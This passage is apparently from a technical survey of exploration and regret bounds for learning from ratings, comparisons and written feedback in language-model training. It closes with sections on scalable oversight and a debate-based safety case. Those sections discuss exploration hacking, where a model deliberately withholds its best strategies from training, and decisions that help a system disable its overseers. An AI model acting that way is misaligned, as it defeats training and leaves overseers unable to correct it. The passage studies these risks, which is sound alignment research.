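In general, these results imply nothing about rewards. A reward function can be written as a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each answer, but low rank in this matrix does not make the eluder dimension small. With a single prompt, the matrix has one row, so its rank is at most 1 whatever the rewards are. Each exact-match reward then has rank 1, yet together they form the indicator class. For the dimension to be small, all the reward functions in F have to be linear in the same features of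 the answer.

One kind of reward that does have this property comes from using a known language model as the judge. The model is given hidden grading instructions h, then the answer f, and the reward is its logit for the token "good". This reward is an entry of the matrix that Golowich and colleagues study. The learner knows the model but not the instructions, so F contains one reward function for each possible h. These functions are all linear in the shared features ψ(f, "good"), and if the matrix has rank d, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε).

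Low rank could make the dimension small in this way, but the experiments don't show that it does. They used fragments of ordinary documents, not answers and instructions for grading them. They also measured average error, which can be small even if the approximation fails badly on a few texts. If the judge is a person, or a model the learner doesn't know, the learner doesn't know the shared features either.

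Related theorems use low rank for a different task, learning the language model itself. Golowich and colleagues prove that a learner can efficiently reconstruct a language model of exactly low rank if it can request the logits after any text. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) also assumes low rank. A request for logits returns a number for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a bandit learner gets one number for a whole answer.

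### The cost of slightly wrong features

All four assumptions are at best approximations. Misspecification is the largest gap between the true reward function and the closest function in F. From here on, ε stands for this gap. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that a linear method on K actions has regret of at most order

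√(dT log(KT)) + εT√d · log T.

The second term grows in proportion to T, so it adds about ε√d to the bound on the loss per round, ignoring the logarithm, and more feedback does not reduce it. For a reward model with 4,096 features, √d is 64. If the best linear function is within 0.02 of the true reward on every text, the term adds 64 · 0.02 = 1.28 per round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss per round can never exceed 1 and the bound gives no information. To reduce the term to 0.1 per round, the error has to be below 0.0016. For an additive rubric with 20 criteria, an error of 0.02 adds only about 0.09 per round.

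The factor √d comes from extrapolation. Suppose there is no noise, and the learner tries a well-chosen set of actions and fits a linear function to their rewards. Its prediction for any other action is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. Lattimore and colleagues use a theorem on experimental design to choose the set so that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most √(2d). If each observed reward is within ε of a linear function, the deviations change the prediction by at most ε√(2d).

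About 4d log log d actions are enough for this, or roughly 35,000 for d = 4,096 features. The action with the highest predicted reward is then within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. At that d, this bound is below 0.1 only if ε is below about 0.0005.

Supervised learning has no such penalty. Lattimore and colleagues point out that a linear fit to n random examples has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε² on further examples from the same source. But a learner that searches for the highest predicted reward will tend to choose texts whose predicted reward is too high, so a reward model can do well on held-out answers and still be unreliable for finding the best one.

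### Accurate features that contain no information

A better algorithm can't always avoid the factor √d. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* for reinforcement learning problems with H steps. The learner can need a number of attempts exponential in H, even if its features approximate the value of every policy with an error of order √(H/d) and it is given the exact effect of each action on the state. Almost all feature maps lead to a hard problem in their construction.

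The lower bound for bandits uses a random direction in d dimensions as the feature vector of each of n texts. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and if d is at least 8 ln(n)/ε², we can choose them so that the inner product of any two has size at most ε. For any text s, the linear function whose weights are the feature vector of s equals 1 on s and lies within ε of 0 on every other text, so it matches the exact-match reward for s up to an error of ε. But the features are random and carry no information about which text is s, so the learner still needs (n + 1)/2 tries on average.

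Linear functions of about 216,000 random features can approximate every exact-match reward over the 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens considered earlier to within 0.2, but these features are useless for finding the right text.

Smaller exceptions are easier to hide. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for some feature maps, finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

½ · exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

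tries, even without noise, provided that δ is larger than ε and there are enough actions. For 4,096 features and an error of 0.02, this gives the following values.

| Allowed gap to the best action | Tries needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.05 | 1.9 × 10³⁵ |

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, compare this result with the positive results based on the eluder dimension. They argue that a small error is evidence of informative features only if there are few features, because enough uninformative features can also achieve a small error. A learner needs few tries to find an action within 1/4 of the best if ε√d is at most 0.01. Their condition for the hard construction with n texts is ε√d ≥ √(8 ln n), where the right-hand side is about 93 for 100-token texts.

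The earlier value of 1.28 lies between these two conditions, so neither determines how hard it is to find an exception worth a full point. The table covers exceptions worth much less. With the same features and error, a learner may need hundreds of millions of tries to come within 0.1 of the best.

The same penalty appears for nonlinear reward classes. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* handles misspecification by enlarging the radius β of the confidence set and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In the bandit version, the true reward can differ from the closest function in F by ε in every round, so β has to grow by about ε²T. The regret bound √(dim · β · T), where dim is the eluder dimension, then gains a term of order εT√dim, so the same ε adds more regret to the bound when the eluder dimension is larger.

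These are worst cases, and real features may be better. For a given feature map, Lattimore and colleagues define λ_q as the most that two linear functions can differ anywhere if they differ by at most 1 on q well-chosen actions. With q tries and no noise, a learner can estimate every reward to within about ε(1 + 2λ_q), but it can't guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ_q). In principle, researchers could compute an upper bound on λ_q for a real reward model's features on any finite collection of texts.

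Learning can also succeed despite large errors in the model if they don't change which action looks best. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a set of problems where LinUCB and an even simpler method have sublinear regret even though the linear model is badly wrong. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) gives some reason to think a learner can beat the ε√d barrier when only a few features matter.

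Nobody seems to know how large the misspecification ε is for text. A reward model's average error on a test set doesn't determine it, because ε is the largest error over all texts. Training against reward models does turn up texts with high scores and low quality, but this doesn't measure ε either, because ε is the error of the best possible weights and the learned weights may be worse.

### What a direct measurement would involve

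No one seems to have published an estimate of the eluder dimension for rewards over text. The known values are theoretical bounds for classes such as linear functions and single ReLUs. There is probably no published estimate of the DEC for text either, and it would be harder to estimate because it involves a game over distributions of answers. The effective rank of reward-model features would be much easier to measure, but no one seems to have published that either. The closest measurements are the singular values that Golowich and colleagues computed, but these describe next-token predictions rather than rewards.

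For linear rewards on fixed features, researchers could find a lower bound on the eluder dimension with little more than linear algebra. They could compute the last-layer features of a million answers, then repeatedly pick an answer whose reward is still undetermined by more than 0.1 given the earlier picks. When no such answer is left, the number of picks is a lower bound on the eluder dimension at precision 0.1. The true dimension might be higher, because a different order or a text outside the collection might make the sequence longer. The result would also not show whether people's judgements are linear in those features.

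Some exploration methods already compute the necessary quantity. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies LinUCB's uncertainty term w(a) to a language model's hidden states. Using this term to pick a varied set of answers at inference time improved performance, as did adding it to the reward as a bonus during reinforcement learning. These results suggest that hidden states carry useful information about which answers are new, but they don't measure how many independent directions the hidden states contain.

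### Exploration experiments with uncertain reward models

Other experiments test whether deliberate exploration reduces the amount of feedback a language model needs. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built SEA, a learner based on Thompson sampling. The feedback in their experiments is a judgment of which of two answers is better. SEA approximates both the posterior and the search through all possible texts.

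SEA replaces the posterior with several small networks trained on top of a frozen language model. Each network predicts rewards, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Instead of drawing from the posterior, SEA picks one network at random. Instead of searching through all texts, it samples a limited number of answers from the current language model and takes the one that the chosen network scores highest. It then compares this answer with the other sampled answers and pairs it with the one where the networks disagree most about which of the two is better.

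Liu and colleagues tested SEA on a summarisation task with three Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A separate reward model replaced human judges. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries to reach the same win rates as a passive learner, whose queries are ordinary samples from the current model.

Two earlier exploration methods did less well as the models grew. APL, which selects pairs of answers using the language model's own implied rewards, learned much faster than the passive learner at 1 billion parameters but performed about the same at 6.9 billion. XPO, which adds an optimistic bonus to DPO, gave a small improvement at 1 billion but fell short at the larger sizes. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, APL started fast but ended below the passive learner, while XPO ended above it. SEA was still the most efficient. The benefit of exploration thus seems to depend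 heavily on the method and the judge.

The best strategy also depended on the goal. Choosing two answers that both looked good gave the highest quality during training, which is what low regret requires. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain comparison gave the lowest quality during training but a better final model. Low regret and fast learning are therefore different goals in practice, and a regret bound covers only the first.

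Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a larger reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Gemma language models using a reward model that represents its own uncertainty and a rule that selects informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They expect a million labels to match a billion used offline, but this thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation.

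Exploration probably accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, because Asghari and colleagues' method also updates the language model as labels arrive, and the offline baseline doesn't. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, passive online learning beat offline learning at every model size.

Twenty thousand labels is far fewer than the 1.7 billion rounds that the linear rate gives for 4,096 features, but this does not mean that the dimension is small. The linear rate is for coming within 0.1 of the best possible text, whereas the experiments compare a trained model with reference answers or with another training method. A model can win such comparisons easily while its answers remain far from the best.

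The learner in SEA also chooses only among answers sampled from its language model. If it samples K candidates for a prompt, the DEC for choosing among them is at most about K/(4γ), even if the DEC over all texts is very large. The learner can therefore succeed within a small set of candidates whatever the eluder dimension over all texts is.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) used a similar ensemble of reward networks but left the language model unchanged and selected the best of several samples at the end. When Liu and colleagues reproduced this design for comparison, more feedback stopped improving the results once the reward model had converged, because the fixed language model kept generating the same kinds of answers.

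Regret bounds that adapt to the data may eventually connect such experiments to the theory. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus computed from past comparisons and proves a regret bound that depends on the data the learner collects. Zhang reports better sample efficiency than strong baselines and argues that the bound can be tighter in practice than a worst-case bound. Computing such a bound during a real training run would give a number for how hard that reward was to explore, at least among the answers the model produced.

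## How comparisons and written feedback change the dimension

The regret bounds described so far assume that the learner sees a score for each answer, but SEA and the method of Asghari and colleagues both learned from comparisons of two answers. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one, so developers commonly train language models on comparisons. A comparison provides less information than two scores would, while a written comment can provide far more. Researchers have adapted the eluder dimension to both comparisons and written comments.

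### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model of comparisons is due to Bradley and Terry (1952). It gives each answer a reward and makes the judge's choice depend on the gap between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(f⋆(a) − f⋆(b)), where σ is the sigmoid.

An answer that is one point better wins about 73% of the time. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, but the constant doesn't change which answer is best.

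The difficulty comes from the flat tails of the sigmoid. When one answer is much better than another, it wins almost every time, so the judge's choice gives little information about the size of the gap. The last column of the table shows an estimate, based on the Hellinger distance, of how many comparisons a learner needs to distinguish each gap from one that is a point larger.

| Gap in reward | Chance that the better answer wins | Comparisons needed |
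|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 57 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 970 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 52,000 |

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, measure this flatness by κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid at any possible gap. If rewards lie between −S and S, gaps lie between −2S and 2S, and κ is about e^(2S), or about 22,000 for S = 5. The slope ratio from the bound for generalised linear models is then κ/4, or about 5,500. This is much larger than the ratio of 37.6 for a sigmoid acting on single scores between −5 and 5, because a gap can be twice as large as a score.

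As with generalised linear models, a small error in a win probability can correspond to an error up to κ times as large in the reward gap, so a simple proof multiplies the whole regret bound by κ. For linear rewards with d features, Ben Yahmed and colleagues list several earlier algorithms with regret of order κd√T.

### Thompson sampling with trajectory comparisons

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves a bound that contains this factor. The setting is reinforcement learning with H steps per episode. The learner chooses its policies by Thompson sampling over value functions, and a judge compares each new trajectory (the complete sequence of states and actions) with one from the previous round's policy.

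The Bellman eluder dimension replaces differences between reward functions with Bellman errors. A candidate's Bellman error at a state and action is the gap between the value it predicts there and the immediate reward plus the value it predicts for the next state. The definition also uses a sequence of probability distributions over states and actions instead of a sequence of single actions. A distribution is ε-independent of the earlier ones if some candidate's average Bellman error under it exceeds ε, while the squares of that candidate's average errors under the earlier distributions sum to at most ε². When H = 1, a Bellman error is the difference between a candidate reward function and the true one, so the definition is close to the ordinary eluder dimension.

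Up to constants, the regret is at most

H√(dim · β · T), with β = κ² · log(HN/δ),

where dim is the Bellman eluder dimension, N is a relative of the covering number and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Because β contains κ², the regret bound is proportional to κ. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but this can't be right. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so κ is at least 4, and for trajectories whose total rewards can differ by 10 it is about 22,000.

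Feng and Fu state a bound on the dimension for linear value functions, of order d up to logarithms. For other classes they assume that the dimension is small. They also assume that the class satisfies a completeness condition once it is enlarged to contain everything posterior sampling might produce. They note that, even for a finite class, this enlargement may make the log covering number grow in proportion to T, which makes the regret bound linear. They leave open whether other classes known to be tractable stay tractable when enlarged.

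### Comparing good answers with each other

A learner can avoid the flat tails by comparing answers of similar quality. These comparisons are the most informative because the sigmoid is steepest where the gap is zero. As the learner improves, both answers in its pairs tend to be good, so the gaps between them shrink.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues build this into a definition. Write q(z) for the gap that a candidate reward function predicts for a pair of answers z, and q⋆(z) for the true gap. A new pair z is independent of the earlier pairs z₁, …, zₙ if some candidate satisfies

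Σ (excess log-loss of q at zᵢ) ≤ ε² and σ′(q⋆(z)) · (q⋆(z) − q(z))² > ε²,

where the sum runs over the earlier pairs and σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The first condition means that the candidate predicts the earlier choices almost as well as the true function does, so they can't rule it out. The second means that the candidate is wrong about the new pair, with the error weighted by the slope at the true gap. If the true gap is 0, an error of more than 2ε is enough. If it is 10, the error has to exceed about 148ε, so uncertainty about the exact size of a huge gap hardly counts. The length of the longest sequence of independent pairs, for some tolerance of at least ε, is the locally sensitive eluder dimension.

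Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that this dimension is of order d log(1 + 1/ε) for linear rewards, and they bound it by the information gain for kernel classes. Neither bound contains κ. For every other class, the dimension in the regret bound remains unknown.

Their algorithm, GINOP, fits a reward function f̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and keeps every function whose log-loss is close to that of the fit. Let ω(a, b) be the most that two of these functions disagree about the gap between a and b. GINOP plays the pair that maximises

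f̂(a) + f̂(b) + ω(a, b).

An answer paired with itself earns no bonus, because its gap is certain to be zero. The loss in a round is the best answer's reward minus the average reward of the two answers played. To bound it, let a⋆ be the best answer and compare the chosen pair (a, b) with the pairs (a⋆, a) and (a⋆, b). Neither can score higher on the criterion, so

f̂(a⋆) + ω(a⋆, a) ≤ f̂(b) + ω(a, b) and f̂(a⋆) + ω(a⋆, b) ≤ f̂(a) + ω(a, b).

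If the true function is among those kept, a⋆ is better than a by at most f̂(a⋆) − f̂(a) + ω(a⋆, a), and the same bound holds with b in place of a. Adding the two bounds and halving the sum shows that the loss is at most ω(a, b). As with optimism for scored answers, the learner can lose a lot only when it is uncertain about the comparison it makes.

Up to logarithms, the total regret is of order

√(dim · log N · T) + κ · dim² · log N,

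where dim is now the locally sensitive eluder dimension and N a covering number. For linear rewards this is d√T + κd³. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct scores. This is true of the term that grows with T, but the other term can be larger for a very long time. With d = 10 and S = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound κd√T allows an average loss of about 7 per round after a billion comparisons, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 10. The new bound allows about 0.022, nearly all of it from the term with κ. The first term overtakes the second only after about five trillion comparisons.

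Bakhtiari and colleagues had earlier confined the exponential factor to a separate term by localising the eluder dimension, and they say this term grows only logarithmically with T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue instead that the term is uncontrolled in general and grows linearly with T for generalised linear models, which would make the bound useless.

In simulations with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, GINOP had lower regret than existing methods for linear, kernel and neural reward models, though one kernel method that works in phases came close. With so few actions, the simulations test how GINOP handles the sigmoid but not how it performs with a large space of answers.

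Better comparisons don't help with exact-match rewards. Suppose only text n earns 1 and every other text earns 0, and the learner compares text 1 with texts 2, 3, …, n − 1 in turn. Both texts in each comparison earn 0, so each wins with probability 1/2. Before each comparison, the earlier results would be just as likely if the new text were the one that earns 1, so the locally sensitive dimension is at least n − 2 for any ε below 1/2.

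### Preferences that go in circles

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a single number, which rules out a judge who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, allow such cycles. In their model,

P(a preferred to b) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where φ(a) lists d known features of answer a and μ is a link such as the sigmoid. The unknown d × d matrix Θ satisfies Θᵀ = −Θ, which makes the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to 1. Its rank is at most 2r.

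There may be no best answer under such preferences, so the learner looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Its regret in a round is how far its win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half. Both policies also incur a penalty, weighted by 1/η, which can keep them close to a reference model.

Lee and colleagues prove that the ordinary eluder dimension of this class is at most of order d² · log(1/ε), times the squared slope ratio of the link. For a linear link they prove a lower bound of

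½d(d − 1) · log₄(S/(√3 · ε)),

where S bounds the size of Θ. The lower bound holds even if the rank is only 2. A matrix of rank 2 can make preferences depend on a single pair of features, and comparisons that test other pairs then reveal nothing about it. With 4,096 features there are about 8.4 million pairs to test. The log covering number is only of order dr up to logarithms, so low rank makes the preferences much cheaper to estimate but not cheaper to explore, at least by this measure.

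Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, had proved a regret bound based on an eluder dimension. Applied to bilinear preferences, it contains the d² and a factor exponential in η. Lee and colleagues replace the eluder dimension with an assumption about coverage. The learner must have an exploration policy whose answers vary in every direction of the feature space, with the variation in the weakest direction measured by a number C_min > 0. One player then follows the best policy under the current estimate, while its opponent follows the exploration policy. If we omit constants and slope factors, the regret is at most of order

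min( ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min, d²√(T/C_min) · log T ).

A second algorithm explores for a fixed number of rounds, fits a low-rank matrix and then commits to the resulting policy. Its regret is of order √(ηrT)/C_min² up to logarithms, with no explicit power of d. But C_min measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, and for features of length at most 1 it can't exceed 1/d. So 1/C_min² is at least d², or about 17 million for 4,096 features. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers may get enough variety by sampling from several language models or at different temperatures. If the samples don't vary in some direction that matters to the judge, the regret bound doesn't apply.

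### Learning without deliberate exploration

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, studies a learner with no exploration policy and no bonus for uncertainty. In each round it samples K answers from the current model, asks the judge for the best one and refits the reward function R̂ to all the data. It then reweights the starting model π₀ to get the next one:

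π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(ηR̂(a)).

Kang counts regret only for the answer with the highest R̂, not for the answers sampled during training. The total regret then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The proof doesn't use any eluder-type measure.

The learner still explores somewhat, because the model keeps sampling at random. If rewards lie between −B and B, reweighting can't reduce any answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(2ηB). The learner therefore keeps trying every answer that the starting model was reasonably likely to write.

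This protection is weak for unlikely answers, and the constant reflects that. It contains the factor

e^(4ηBK)/γ₀²,

where γ₀ measures how easily comparisons of the starting model's own answers expose a reward function with the wrong top answer. With η = 1 and two answers per round, the exponential is about 3,000 for B = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ for B = 5. Now suppose that two reward functions differ only on one answer, which the starting model writes with probability α. A sampled pair contains that answer with probability at most 2α, so γ₀ is at most proportional to α and the constant is at least proportional to 1/α². For an answer with a probability of one in a million, this contributes a factor of about 10¹². Greedy learning works for answers that the starting model already tends to find, as with the right-or-wrong rewards that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu studied.

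The theorem also requires the best answer to lead every other answer by a fixed margin on every prompt. Two equally good phrasings of the best answer violate this. Kang responds that one can often merge answers whose quality differs imperceptibly.

Wu and colleagues had shown that the same kind of learner has regret of order log T when regret is measured on the sampled answers and includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Kang attributes this growth to the model's deliberate randomness. However, the benchmark policy is random in the same way, so the growth must come from remaining errors in the estimated rewards, which can change the sampling probabilities without changing the top answer.

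Kang's simulation used six actions with five features each, for 200 rounds and 50 runs. The regret of the top-ranked action fell to almost zero well before round 100. But the second action in every pair was drawn uniformly from the six, so the learner tried each action often, regardless of what it had learned. With 10⁴⁷⁰ texts to choose from, uniform sampling would not let the learner try each one often.

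### Feedback in words

Written feedback can make unnecessary the search that a learner would still need with comparisons. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that never sees a reward but receives text, such as a critique or a hint, after each action. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each of which determines the reward of every action and the feedback the learner would receive for it.

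The learner also has a verifier, which takes an action, the feedback and a hypothesis, and returns a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. Suppose the learner is guessing the six-word passphrase from earlier, and the feedback is that the second word is the first mistake. The verifier rejects every passphrase that has a different first word from the guess or the same second word. The remaining passphrases all have a loss of 0, so the verifier doesn't identify the right one.

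In the ordinary eluder dimension, rewards play two roles. They determine what the learner can conclude from earlier actions, and they determine whether the remaining uncertainty matters. Xu and colleagues use feedback for the first role and keep reward for the second. For two hypotheses h and h′, let Lᵢ be the expected verifier loss of h on the feedback that h′ would generate for action aᵢ, minus the smallest expected loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. An action a is ε-transfer independent of a₁, …, aₙ if there are two hypotheses with

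Σ Lᵢ ≤ ε² and |r_h(a) − r_h′(a)| > ε,

where r_h(a) is the reward of a under h. The earlier feedback then can't separate the two hypotheses, although they disagree about the reward of a. As in the ordinary definition, the transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest independent sequence.

Xu and colleagues use an example to illustrate the effect of feedback. A learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, each with m possible values, and earns a reward only if every step is correct. The passphrase has this form, with L = 6 and m = 7,776.

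| Feedback on a guess | Order of the transfer eluder dimension | For the passphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is entirely right | mᴸ | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Position of the first mistake | mL | 46,656 |
| Position and correction of the first mistake | L | 6 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

Knowing the position of the first mistake lets the learner find the passphrase one word at a time, and a correction gives it the right word, so it doesn't have to search the list of 7,776 words. Each correction supplies ln 7,776, or about 9 nats, of information, and six of them supply the 54 nats that identify the passphrase. The learner doesn't need to play special revealing actions to get this information, because every wrong guess produces a correction.

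More generally, suppose the verifier separates any two hypotheses at least as well as the squared difference in their rewards does, up to a constant factor. Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer eluder dimension, with the loss rescaled by that factor, is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension. But the transfer eluder dimension is infinite if the feedback is random text, or if the rewards are unknown and the reviewer praises every answer in the same words.

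The transfer eluder dimension can also be infinite when learning is trivial. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the other actions' rewards, the learner can never determine those rewards, but it can play the best action from the second round on. Xu and colleagues note that their measure therefore gives no lower bound on regret. The ordinary eluder dimension has the same weakness, as the threshold rewards showed.

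### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses whose average verifier loss so far is close to the smallest. If some action is optimal under all of them, HELiX plays it. Otherwise it plays the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis, as an optimistic learner would. The first check lets HELiX stop exploring once the feedback is enough to identify the best action, even if other rewards are still unknown.

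Its regret is at most of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim,

up to logarithms, where dim is the transfer eluder dimension and N the covering number of the hypotheses. The power 3/4 arises because the theorem assumes only that the verifier's loss is bounded. With a squared-error loss it improves to 1/2. For the passphrase with corrections, dim is about 6 and log N about 54, so the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 after about 19 million rounds, ignoring constants. A learner that simply copies each correction makes at most six wrong guesses.

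Besides a verifier, the theorem requires that the learner be able to compute the reward of any action under any hypothesis, and that the true hypothesis be among those it considers. The feedback can be noisy, but it must be unbiased, in the sense that the true hypothesis has the smallest expected loss for every action. A critic who regularly marks a correct word as the first mistake would violate this condition, and the learner might discard the true hypothesis.

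Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX that uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model samples N lines of reasoning that fit the feedback so far, treats them as hypotheses and proposes one action for each. It then scores every action under every hypothesis, which gives an N × N table. If one action scores at least as high as the others under every hypothesis, HELiX plays it. Otherwise, HELiX plays the action with the highest single score in the table.

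In tests on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX collected more total reward than a baseline that wrote one line of reasoning and acted on it, and more than a version without the check for agreement. The advantage over the baseline was large in Minesweeper, where a player has to gather information before moving safely. These results support combining several hypotheses with a stopping rule, but they don't test the regret bound. The same model proposes the hypotheses and judges whether they fit the feedback, and a handful of sampled hypotheses may not include the true one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can propose plausible hypotheses. They also say that one can't estimate the transfer eluder dimension directly when a language model does the learning.

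## What such a bound would promise for a model trained under oversight

A reviewer can save a learner an enormous search by correcting the first mistake in each guess, but only if the reviewer recognises the mistake. Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise a model whose work they can't fully check. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, existing methods typically offer experimental evidence, not formal guarantees. A regret bound would be a formal guarantee. If the ratings measure what people want and every bad answer loses at least half a point, an average regret of 0.01 means that at most 2% of answers are bad.

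### When no single mistake matters much

*Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a setting in which such an average is enough. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to retrain it. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, and k the number of decisions made before developers can retrain the system on its latest data. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, to at most order ρk√T. If k = 1,000 and constants are ignored, the bound on the average loss per decision falls to 1% of ρ after ten billion decisions.

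Decisions can also have delayed effects. Christiano defines Uₜ(y) as the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and behaves as an aligned system from then on. Starting from a fully aligned system, we can replace each aligned output y⋆ with the real system's output y, one round at a time. Each replacement lowers expected utility by Uₜ(y⋆) − Uₜ(y), and these differences add up to the total loss. Each decision can therefore be treated as one round with reward Uₜ. A decision that later helps the system disable its overseers has a low Uₜ, but training discourages it only if the overseer also gives it a low rating.

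The ρk√T comes from stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which has a regret bound of this form for convex losses. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects similar behaviour from them, partly because any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why the aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

This bound contains no eluder dimension because it takes the size of the gradient estimates as given. With one rating per round, that assumption obscures how hard it is to explore. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities the model gives to texts, so convexity holds. But to estimate the gradient without bias from one rating, the learner has to divide the rating by the probability of the text it sampled, which multiplies the rating by a million for a text the model writes once in a million samples.

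### The exchange about exponential bounds

In a discussion under an FAQ on Christiano's research agenda, a questioner asked why such bounds aren't exponentially large. The agenda involves training a model A on the judgements of Amplify(A), a slower system that answers hard questions by calling A many times on easier ones. The questioner quoted a bandit bound of 2√(K log K · T) for K arms and took K to be the number of hypotheses that A competes with. That number is exponentially large, so Amplify(A) would apparently have to rate exponentially many answers before the bound became useful.

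Christiano replied that the two Ks stand for different things. The K inside the logarithm is the size of the hypothesis class, which can be exponential without making the bound exponential. The other K measures how hard exploration is. He described it informally as the number of options a learner has to try at random before it is sure to get a useful signal, and added that its true value is usually "a problem-specific mess". The number of possible outputs is only an upper limit on this second K.

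He named Exp4 as the simplest algorithm that separates the two quantities, though not a good one for this purpose. Exp4 chooses among N policies with K actions, and its regret is of order √(KT log N), which is still useless for texts. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) also separates the two quantities for finite classes, using the eluder dimension to measure exploration.

One of Christiano's two hopes for avoiding exponential time was demonstrations, which Amplify(A) could supply. If an expert shows the model a good option in each round, the difficulty of exploration should depend on how accurately the model imitates the expert, not on the number of possible outputs. This agrees with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result that a learner needs few ratings when its starting model already has a fair chance of answering correctly. Foster and Rakhlin also note that existing guarantees for policy-gradient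 methods require data that already cover the relevant states. But demonstrations help only where Amplify(A) can produce a good answer itself, not just recognise one.

He also hoped that exploration is tractable in many reinforcement learning problems despite their size, for various complicated reasons. Linear rewards are one reason, but he didn't claim that rewards over text have any particular structure.

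### Exploration guarantees in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers would train the agent through debate, using a two-player game suggested by the UK AI Security Institute. One player defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulated human judge settles only the smallest claims.

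If training brings both players close to their best strategies, and those strategies are honest, then the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Continued training during deployment is meant to keep the error rate below a somewhat higher limit. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss could then be at most of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is Christiano's, and the second comes from errors that debate fails to correct. With k = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and constants ignored, both terms equal 10,000ρ after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is 100,000ρ and the second is 1,000,000ρ. More training therefore can't bring the bound on the average loss below ε′ρ.

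The argument also needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't missing substantial reward from strategies it hasn't tried. A model could miss these strategies because they are hard to find, but Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is easier to define than scheming because it concerns performance on a clear objective. But they don't know how to obtain the guarantee and call this a major gap.

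A small eluder dimension would not guarantee low regret for a model that withholds its best answers. The regret theorem applies to a learner that plays the optimistic action or samples from its posterior, and such a model does neither.

One commenter on the forum version of UK AISI's sketch argued that a full solution to exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment itself, because it would have to make a model reveal any password it knows, however hard the password is to find by search. In the passphrase example, a model that knows the six words but never writes them gets a reward of 0 in every round, and so does a model that doesn't know them, so the two can't be distinguished by ratings alone. The commenter added that ordinary exploration might also fail, because the tree of possible arguments is exponentially large.

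### How many ratings a guarantee would take

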